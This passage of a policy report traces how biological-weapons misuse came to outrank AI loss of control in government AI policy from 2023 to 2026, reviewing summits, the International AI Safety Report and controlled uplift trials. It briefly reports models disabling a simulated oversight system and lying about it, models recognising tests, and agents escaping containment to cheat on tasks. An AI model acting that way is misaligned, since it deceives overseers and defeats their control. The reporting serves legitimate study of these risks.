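Harris wanted AI safety to cover this "full spectrum" of risk. A White House background note in The American Presidency Project (2023) lists this broader definition as the first of the speech's three goals. The British, by contrast, had deliberately built the summit around misuse and loss of control.

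The only sum of money Harris mentioned in the speech was also for existing harms. She announced that ten philanthropies had initially committed $200 million for work on subjects such as workers' rights, transparency and discrimination. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute to develop standards for testing models, but did not say which dangers it would test for first. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) opened with her call to protect the public and democracy, and quoted the line on bioweapons further down.

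### From Seoul to New Delhi

Governments were much more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders' declaration, from ten countries and the EU, is general, but ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed a statement about "severe risks", reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The ministers gave two examples of abilities that could pose such risks. The first was meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was evading human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating and adapting without human permission. Nuclear weapons and cyber attacks do not appear in either example.

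The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. Executive Order 14110 had treated evasion only as a capability. By adding "propensity", the ministers also covered what a model might tend to do, which is central to misalignment. They wanted more empirical data on the most autonomous systems, while for weapons they could refer to existing treaties, including the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons.

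Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit said they would work on thresholds at which risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The plan covered both biological and chemical weapons and AI evading human oversight, but summaries again left one of them out. The first bullet point of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions only the weapons, while the summary in MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) mentions only evading human oversight. MLex also reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreement.

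The United States did not sign the main statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 and warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. By the New Delhi summit a year later, the summits had moved away from their original purpose, which TIME (2026) described as coordinating action against threats from advanced AI.

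Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. Aletihad (2026) described the wording on safety as cautious and quoted its statement that deepening understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The newspaper itself listed fears of devastating new pathogens among AI's safety risks. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

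### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's most lasting product is probably a series of scientific reports, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, that grew out of governments' request at Bletchley for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

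The report still separates the two dangers. It lists biological and chemical risks under malicious use, after crime, manipulation and cyber attacks, and loss of control under malfunctions, after ordinary unreliability. Each has a section of seven or eight pages, and the report does not rank one above the other.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes biological risk as a more immediate concern than loss of control. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons. On loss of control, the report concludes that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" and that experts disagree widely about how likely the danger is. It adds that governments may still need to prepare well in advance, because some experts consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible.

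The section counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It excludes people gradually handing over decisions, which British officials had counted as one route to loss of control in 2023. It also sets out three conditions for loss of control to happen: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

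By then there was experimental evidence on the first two conditions, which Bengio had mostly lacked when he testified to the Senate. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. But those instructions pushed the models towards extreme behaviour, and models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release. They still could not reliably complete some steps needed for self-replication, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks.

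### Control moves up the agenda in 2026

The report covered evidence published before December 2025, and events soon changed the political emphasis. On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), whose title named only one of the two dangers. The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

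Two days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had launched coordinated cyber attacks. "This Council faces an unprecedented threat," he said (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). His speech is compatible with the February report, because an agent can break out of a test and still be brought back under control, but he could now point to real incidents.

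International texts continued to address misuse. On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises a common framework for testing models and managing their risks. It focuses first on misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and then on growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". The order is the same as at Bletchley, but the signatories named both dangers much more plainly. The United States, Britain and China were not among the first governments to sign.

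Control was again a prominent topic at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks. The summit's call to action, as Xinhua described it, was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

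## Did later tests bear out the biological warnings?

Later tests bore out only part of the biological warnings. By 2025, the best chatbots outscored specialists on a written test of practical virology. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, run that summer, novices with chatbots were no more likely to complete the work than novices with only the internet. By December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a biological attack carried out with AI's help.

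### Two objections and a fair test

The first of critics' two main objections to the 2023 warnings was that chatbots might add nothing to what a search engine already offered. When the MIT classroom exercise appeared, critics said the same information was in textbooks and online, according to *Reassessing AI and Biorisk*, a spring 2024 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The Center thought this was fair, although it had organised the statement on extinction. It wanted researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger that would not exist without AI.

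The other objection was that making a weapon depends on hands-on skill, known as tacit knowledge, that text cannot supply. People can read in a manual that cells should look healthy, but they usually learn what that means by examining a lot of them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had questioned the drug-discovery study on these grounds, set out the argument at length in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, written years before ChatGPT.

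The search-engine objection gets weaker if chatbots improve. The objection about hands-on skill could hold even for a chatbot that never makes a mistake.

A fair test of either needs enough participants and a control group of similar people who do the same task with only the internet. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a chatbot and 20% succeed with one. If each group has n people, chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 0.5/√n. That is 16 percentage points for groups of 10, which is larger than the real gap of 10 points, but only 3.5 points for groups of 200.

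The task also has to be realistic. Only laboratory work can test the objection about hands-on skill, and the chatbot in the trial should answer dangerous questions, because a determined attacker may find a way around its refusals. Researchers use harmless stand-ins for safety, so even the best trial only approximates the real task.

### The planning trials

RAND ran the first substantial controlled test in the summer of 2023, with Gryphon's help. Researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Twelve main teams of three people worked on four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

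Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND took the geometric mean of each plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product) because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 overall, instead of the ordinary average of 5.

RAND and Gryphon gave three different accounts of the results. RAND's preliminary report in October 2023, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), left the practical effect of chatbots to future research. In December, Gryphon's Casagrande told Schumer's forum that teams with a chatbot had planned the operational side "significantly better", but not the scientific side. He called this finding preliminary because there were few teams. RAND's final report in January 2024, which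 had the same main title (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), found no statistically significant difference on either side.

| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | With chatbot A | With chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Combined | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams using chatbot A still showed the operational advantage that Casagrande described, scoring 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams. But a gap this large would appear about 14% of the time if the chatbot made no difference (p = 0.14), and researchers usually want a figure below 5%. Neither Casagrande nor RAND explained why their conclusions differed. Casagrande may have been using earlier scores, or he may not have meant "significantly" in the statistical sense.

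With so few teams, one unusual team could change the averages. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and its biological score was the lowest of the four. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point in the combined score, but the difference they found was 0.22 points in favour of the internet-only teams.

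Three extra teams, all with chatbots, showed how much results depended on who was on the team. Two teams whose members knew little about biology or chatbots came last and third from last out of 15. The third, made up of experts in getting round chatbot safeguards, came first, but its members earned their biological score mainly by reading scientific papers. That team also skipped the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

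None of the plans was good enough to act on. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, so its users often went back to Google, and the trial may have partly measured its refusals instead of its knowledge. RAND nevertheless announced in a press release that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the findings of a study that had only looked at planning. The report itself said more cautiously that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

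OpenAI published a bigger trial within days. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered written questions on five stages of making and using a biological weapon, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

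On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 saved no time. OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift". It also found that instructions for dangerous work were easier to find online than it had expected, which supports the search-engine objection. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects, that GPT-4 had no browsing or data analysis tools, and that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

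The Center for AI Safety reported a complaint that OpenAI had set too high a threshold for statistical significance. The right threshold depends on which mistake would be worse. A drug regulator sets a high one to avoid approving a useless medicine, but a company looking for signs of a catastrophic danger might prefer a few false alarms to a missed warning. OpenAI cautioned against relying only on statistical significance. In a similar trial by Anthropic in early 2024, people using a version of Claude 3 without safeguards did slightly better than the control group, but not by enough to trigger the company's internal review.

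### Models pass the virologists

Results on written tests changed quickly after that. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity research group SecureBio designed. It covers how to carry out laboratory methods and fix experiments that have gone wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model released that November, virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

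Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below world-class experts on this test to scoring comfortably above them, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. This was much stronger evidence of expertise than anything available in 2023, when a single former postdoctoral researcher had judged the models' answers on a virus.

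A high score still doesn't show that a beginner could use the knowledge. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. According to the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026), Jasper Götting of SecureBio has acknowledged that it isn't obvious exactly what such multiple-choice tests measure. He defends them as a way to monitor models between laboratory trials. A written test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large laboratory trial costs millions.

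Anthropic had also repeated the planning trials with newer models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's result, since the models of mid-2025 were much better than those of 2023.

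This was the clearest evidence so far against the search-engine objection, at least for planning. Anthropic was testing its own product, although it had little commercial reason to exaggerate this ability. It also called text-based trials imperfect proxies for a real attempt, which would require materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

### Why companies added safeguards in 2025

Anthropic applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included automatic filters that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons first.

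Anthropic gave two reasons for this focus. A virus can spread far beyond an attacker's targets, so the consequences could be unusually severe. Materials were also getting easier to obtain, with cheaper made-to-order DNA and standardised laboratory kits, so lack of knowledge might account for more of what still held attackers back. Anthropic described the danger as unlikely but severe, and said its staff disagreed about how large it was.

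Other companies took similar precautions that year for the same reason, according to the International AI Safety Report.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof. In 2023, people who warned about biological misuse had to show that chatbots were dangerous, but by 2025 the companies were adding safeguards because they could not show that their chatbots were safe. The safeguards are therefore evidence of uncertainty, and they do not prove that any company had found its model could guide someone in making a weapon.

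### Novices in the laboratory

Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology procedures with or without Claude. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. The trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question, so Anthropic helped pay for a much larger one.

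Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

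The participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, over up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used a harmless virus and together represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as the main measure of success. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with chatbots either cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

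The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer people finished than planned, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results were better for the AI group:

- Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it.
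- People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of some real benefit at about 86%. They had not planned this calculation in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

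The trial did not fully support either objection. Chatbots did not clearly help more than the internet, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because video can show a technique. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. But more than half the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge.

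The most common explanation for the result was that novices lacked practical skill. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND found another cause by reading participants' laboratory notebooks and chatbot conversations. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which seemed to show that the laboratory work was the main obstacle.

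But many of the 56 requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, counted only 29 people whose final attempt could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the laboratory part could be as high as 41%. The chatbots had often given bad advice on which materials to choose, so the models caused some of the failures. The researchers also reported that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

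Their findings do not show how novices would do with the newer models, because advice that works on a computer may still fail when a novice follows it. In June 2026, nearly a year after the Active Site trial ended, Götting still counted it as the only sufficiently large laboratory study. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a participant at a June 2025 meeting had pointed out a similar delay, with research published in 2024 on models from 2022 influencing policy in 2025.

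### How accurate was Amodei's forecast?

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023. In his written statement, he warned of a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would fill in all the missing pieces of making a biological weapon within two to three years, which meant between July 2025 and July 2026.

He was mostly right about knowledge. By the start of the period, models were outscoring specialists on the virology test and clearly improving novices' written plans. But AI had not filled in every piece, since the chatbots in the Active Site trial were still recommending the wrong materials that summer. Those errors also count against Casagrande's December 2023 prediction that, unless someone prevented it, the following year's models would make few enough errors to support a multi-step scientific project.

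The laboratory evidence covers only the start of the period in Amodei's forecast, because the two-year mark fell in the middle of the Active Site trial. At that point, AI had not clearly increased the number of novices who could do the work. The models of mid-2026 were better, but nobody had tested them in a comparable trial, so his forecast for laboratory ability is unproved.

The public record contains suspicious research but no known weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harm that the company said it had disrupted since December 2025. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five cases in which users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026)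 reports that in one case Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function work.

The person was applying for a research grant, so was probably a working scientist rather than the amateur Amodei had warned about. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported for the New York Times that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. The same experiments can help scientists develop vaccines. Anthropic said it had tightened the restrictions on its latest models.

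The lack of attacks is only weak evidence against the forecast, since biological terrorism was already very rare. Mouton and colleagues found 36 biological attacks, most of which killed nobody, among 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years. That is about 0.017%, not the 0.0001% printed in their report, or roughly two biological attacks every three years. If AI had doubled the rate, we would expect about four in three years, an increase that would be hard to distinguish from chance. A rise in the risk of a mass-casualty attack would be even harder to detect.

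Amodei's forecast is also hard to test because it came with a condition about safeguards, and the companies did introduce them. Safeguards on commercial chatbots don't fully explain the lack of attacks, though, since people can remove safeguards from openly released models. The spoken version of his forecast, that AI could enable many more people to carry out large attacks, went well beyond what the evidence has since shown.

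### The strongest sceptical and worried readings

Sceptics can make a strong case from the Active Site trial. The researchers gave novices a working laboratory, materials, up to 156 hours and the best chatbots available, with no safety filters. About 95% of the people with chatbots still failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, combine all the steps and avoid the police, none of which the trial included. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reported in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) that many scientists think existing protective measures are enough.

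The same trial can also support the case for worry. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. A real group could work for years, divide the tasks and recruit someone with training. For such a group, even a modest improvement from AI might matter. The models in the trial were also already out of date when the results appeared.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that companies' safety assessments relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and used inadequate tests, which could create a false sense of security. RAND published the paper less than two years after saying in a press release that language models did not increase the risk.

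Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, made the argument more precise by separating the skills grouped together as tacit knowledge. They estimated that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to causing harm need only the basic skills. As evidence that these are attainable, they cited the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual genetic engineering competition.

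The two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attacker would need. Degree figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but those people had teachers, and coursework is easier than making a weapon. Better models could raise the success rate quickly if the main problem in 2025 was bad advice, but they may help much less if it was a lack of judgement that takes years to develop.

Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help to settle this. *Five Things* reports that the US government's voluntary review of new AI models, introduced in June 2026, focuses on cyber attacks and leaves out biology, so it will not help. Some worried researchers are still fairly hopeful about prevention. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report in August 2026 described AI-enabled biological weapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable, and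 proposed nine strategies for reducing the danger.

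## Why did biological misuse get ahead of loss of control?

The White House did not explain in its 2023 texts why it gave biological misuse more attention than loss of control, but some of the people involved have explained their own part. Amodei told senators he thought it best to approach long-term risks indirectly. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI and now advises Anthropic, later said in an interview quoted by AlterNet that AI's abilities in biology were "something that we were very alert to in the Biden administration", and pointed to the long section on biology in Executive Order 14110 as evidence.

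Anything further has to be inferred from who did what, and when. There are five plausible explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| **Existing institutions.** Governments already had offices, laws and budgets for biological weapons, and had just been through a pandemic. | Biology gets concrete tasks, most of them extensions of earlier work. |
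| **Demonstrations.** Experts could question a chatbot and show officials the answers. | Attention follows test results, and shifts when someone demonstrates a different danger. |
| **Choice of message.** Company leaders and campaigners decided to lead with biology. | Officials take up biology after hearing those people, and follow them when they change the subject. |
| **A funded network.** Donors, fellowships and think tanks carried the concern into government. | The concern appears where members of the network work. |
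| **Commercial interest.** The warning suited companies that do not publish their models' weights. | Those companies warn the loudest, and new rules fall hardest on openly released models. |

### Offices, laws and a recent pandemic

DNA screening is the best evidence for the role of existing institutions. Experts had long recommended making it compulsory, and most commercial suppliers had already committed to it through an industry body, according to CSET. Officials who wanted to act on AI and biology could therefore take up a proposal others had already worked out.

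Officials who wanted to address loss of control had much less to work with. There was no ingredient whose sellers they could ask to screen orders, and the government had no comparable guidance on systems that resist shutdown. The order's treatment of cyber attacks fits this explanation too. The government had long-established cyber security agencies, and cyber attacks received about as much attention in the order as biology did.

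The biological institutions were less organised than this may suggest. No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, and the work is spread across laboratory safety, public health and diplomacy. Most of the institutions already existed, and the pandemic was three years old, when NIST published a risk framework in January 2023 that did not mention biological weapons. The institutions and the pandemic therefore cannot explain why biology entered AI policy that summer. They better explain why the order could then give so many detailed instructions on it.

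In Trump's second term, the White House lost most of its biosecurity staff, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 still warned about AI and pathogens. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year back. The new screening policy then arrived 15 months late. The continued warning and the delay suggest that offices matter more for carrying out a policy than for choosing it.

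### How much did the demonstrations matter?

The order of events in 2023 mostly fits the second explanation. OpenAI published its weapons tests in March, Gryphon was testing Anthropic's models during the first half of the year, and biology came first in the White House commitments in July. At some point that year, a visitor took the box of test tubes to the White House. Bloomberg Law identified the visitor as Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector. If that is right, his background gave officials good reason to listen.

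People who took part have said that evidence mattered in general. In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said people should bring data to policy fights and that understanding the technology gives them a large advantage. He acknowledged that lobbying was also a key part of how the government makes decisions. Amodei wrote in 2026 that most policymakers had been hard to convince while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. Buchanan was defending his own record, though, and neither man was explaining why biology came ahead of loss of control.

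Buchanan's main example, the controls on exporting advanced computer chips to China, partly contradicts the explanation. In 2021, he and a few colleagues believed that computing power would make AI important to national security, but they could not prove it. They still persuaded the White House to act in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so a forecast from trusted insiders was sometimes enough to change policy.

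Officials could justify the chip controls without relying on the forecast. Buchanan recalled that they had cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking, uses that already existed. DNA screening had the same advantage, because it would be worthwhile even if the warnings about chatbots were wrong. A rule about AI systems that deceive their developers would have been much harder to justify to someone who doubted that such systems were coming.

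A demonstration was not always enough to get a risk into policy, either. Ekins briefed the White House science office on his drug-discovery software in March 2022, but the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that October did not mention weapons. This may be because few officials had ever used such software, whereas any of them could try ChatGPT by the spring of 2023.

The concern was also older than the chatbot tests. Eric Schmidt warned about AI and biological conflict in September 2022, and Matheny did so before GPT-4's release. The tests may have made officials take the concern more seriously.

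ARC had also tested GPT-4 for signs of loss of control, but the model had failed to copy itself. The biological tests had fallen well short of a weapon too, yet officials could interpret the two results quite differently. When a chatbot gives some correct answers about a virus, part of the danger seems to exist already, whereas a model's failure to copy itself naturally suggests that people are still in control.

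### Leading with biology

Amodei's testimony is the clearest case of someone deliberately choosing which danger to emphasise, and the press picked up that emphasis. Reuters reported that senators of both parties were alarmed about malicious uses of AI and were focusing on biological attack. That was slightly misleading, because the senators also spent time on elections and Google's stake in Anthropic, but it shows which warning reporters thought was most important.

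Congress had also dealt with dangerous instructions before. Semafor recalled that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to make it illegal to publish bomb recipes online. Congress eventually banned this in narrow circumstances, apparently with little effect. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus is easy to see as a newer version of the same problem. However, home-made bombs had already killed hundreds of people, while nobody had used a chatbot to make a biological weapon.

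The timing is a problem for this explanation. The White House announced its commitments on 21 July, four days before Amodei testified and five days before Anthropic published its account of the Gryphon study, so neither the testimony nor the account could have put biology first on the list. Anthropic's private briefings might have, but Amodei did not say when they took place.

Nor did everyone lead with biology. Altman mentioned it only when a senator pressed him for examples, and Bengio and Russell concentrated on control.

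It is also hard to tell whether Amodei emphasized biological misuse out of sincere belief or mainly because it was a persuasive example. He told senators that it was closer than loss of control and easier to approach through policy, but he would have given the same testimony with either motive.

In June 2026, company leaders again chose to warn about biology. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) covered their joint letter to Congress, part of the campaign for compulsory DNA screening. It appeared on 5 June, three days after Trump signed an executive order on AI that was mainly about cyber security. If company leaders could set the government's priorities simply by choosing a message, biology should have been more prominent in that order. The government did publish a stricter screening policy in November, but Trump had ordered it a year before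 the letter.

### Fellows, funders and RAND

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a charitable funder financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded work on both AI risks and pandemics. In October 2023, Politico reported that the group was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

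Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff, but many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

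The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people and places them in government as fellows, received almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy for its 2022 fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon worked independently of its donors and took no policy positions, and that fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. He also said Horizon would refuse money from anyone who seemed to be supporting the fellowships to influence a particular policy.

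A fellowship can affect policy through the people it selects, even if it gives them no instructions. Most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, so an office that took one might well hear more about the overlap between the two. But the money was small by Washington standards. Lazzaro noted that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

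In December 2023, Politico published a second report, on RAND's part in drafting Executive Order 14110. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to Cruz, Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Section 4 contains both the reporting rule and the biological tasks.

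Cruz also wrote that the order included all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to Congress that September. This overlap does not show that RAND was responsible for each provision. The letter is also a hostile source, because Cruz wrote it mainly to accuse the Biden administration of planning to use AI rules for censorship.

According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described its role more modestly, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND exists to research critical topics and share its work.

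Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, in two gifts to be spent at Matheny's discretion. It said the first, of $5.5 million, would pay for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and the second, of $10.5 million, would also support RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Matheny had other ties to the network. According to Cruz's letter, he sat on Horizon's board and was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic.

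Matheny had also worked in Biden's White House until June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how he recruited Buchanan to the White House from CSET, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the funding does not show that anyone was following a donor's orders.

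There is therefore good evidence that people in this network worked on AI policy and that some helped with the order, but this is much weaker evidence about why biology came ahead of loss of control. The critics in Politico's reporting complained that the network was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, a description that fits loss of control at least as well as biological misuse. Open Philanthropy listed both RAND gifts under its work on risks from advanced AI, not its separate programme on biosecurity. The network could help explain why both dangers appear in section 4, but not why biology takes up so much more of it.

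Matheny and Buchanan's earlier time in government is another problem for this explanation. Both worked in the White House in the period before it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which mentioned neither biological misuse nor loss of control. So having people in the right positions may have been necessary, but it was not enough to get either danger into the Blueprint.

### The Johns Hopkins meeting

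On 29 November 2023, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought together many of the people working on AI and biology at a meeting in Washington. The centre's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) lists 51 participants. Nineteen were US officials, ten of them from the White House, and nine worked for AI companies. RAND sent four people, including Alstott, and four officials from the British Cabinet Office joined remotely.

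The meeting could not have influenced the order, which Biden had signed a month earlier. Participants were already discussing what the law should require beyond the order. Afterwards, the centre recommended that the government prohibit the release of highly capable models until developers had evaluated them for pandemic risks and reduced any they found. It also wanted Congress to make companies liable if they failed to meet a standard of care.

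These were strong proposals for a danger that the centre itself called "nascent". It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much AI models would lower the barriers to making biological weapons, but argued for acting anyway because the models were improving quickly and a pandemic might be unstoppable. People who want early action on loss of control argue in much the same way, so uncertainty about the danger cannot fully explain why biological misuse made more progress than loss of control.

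The centre published the recommendations as its own views and did not claim that the participants agreed. It has a financial link to the wider network through a grant of $86,981 that Open Philanthropy lists for the centre's 2024 scholars programme. The grant is small, and the centre's specialists would have had professional reasons to worry about pandemics without it.

### Did the warning suit the companies?

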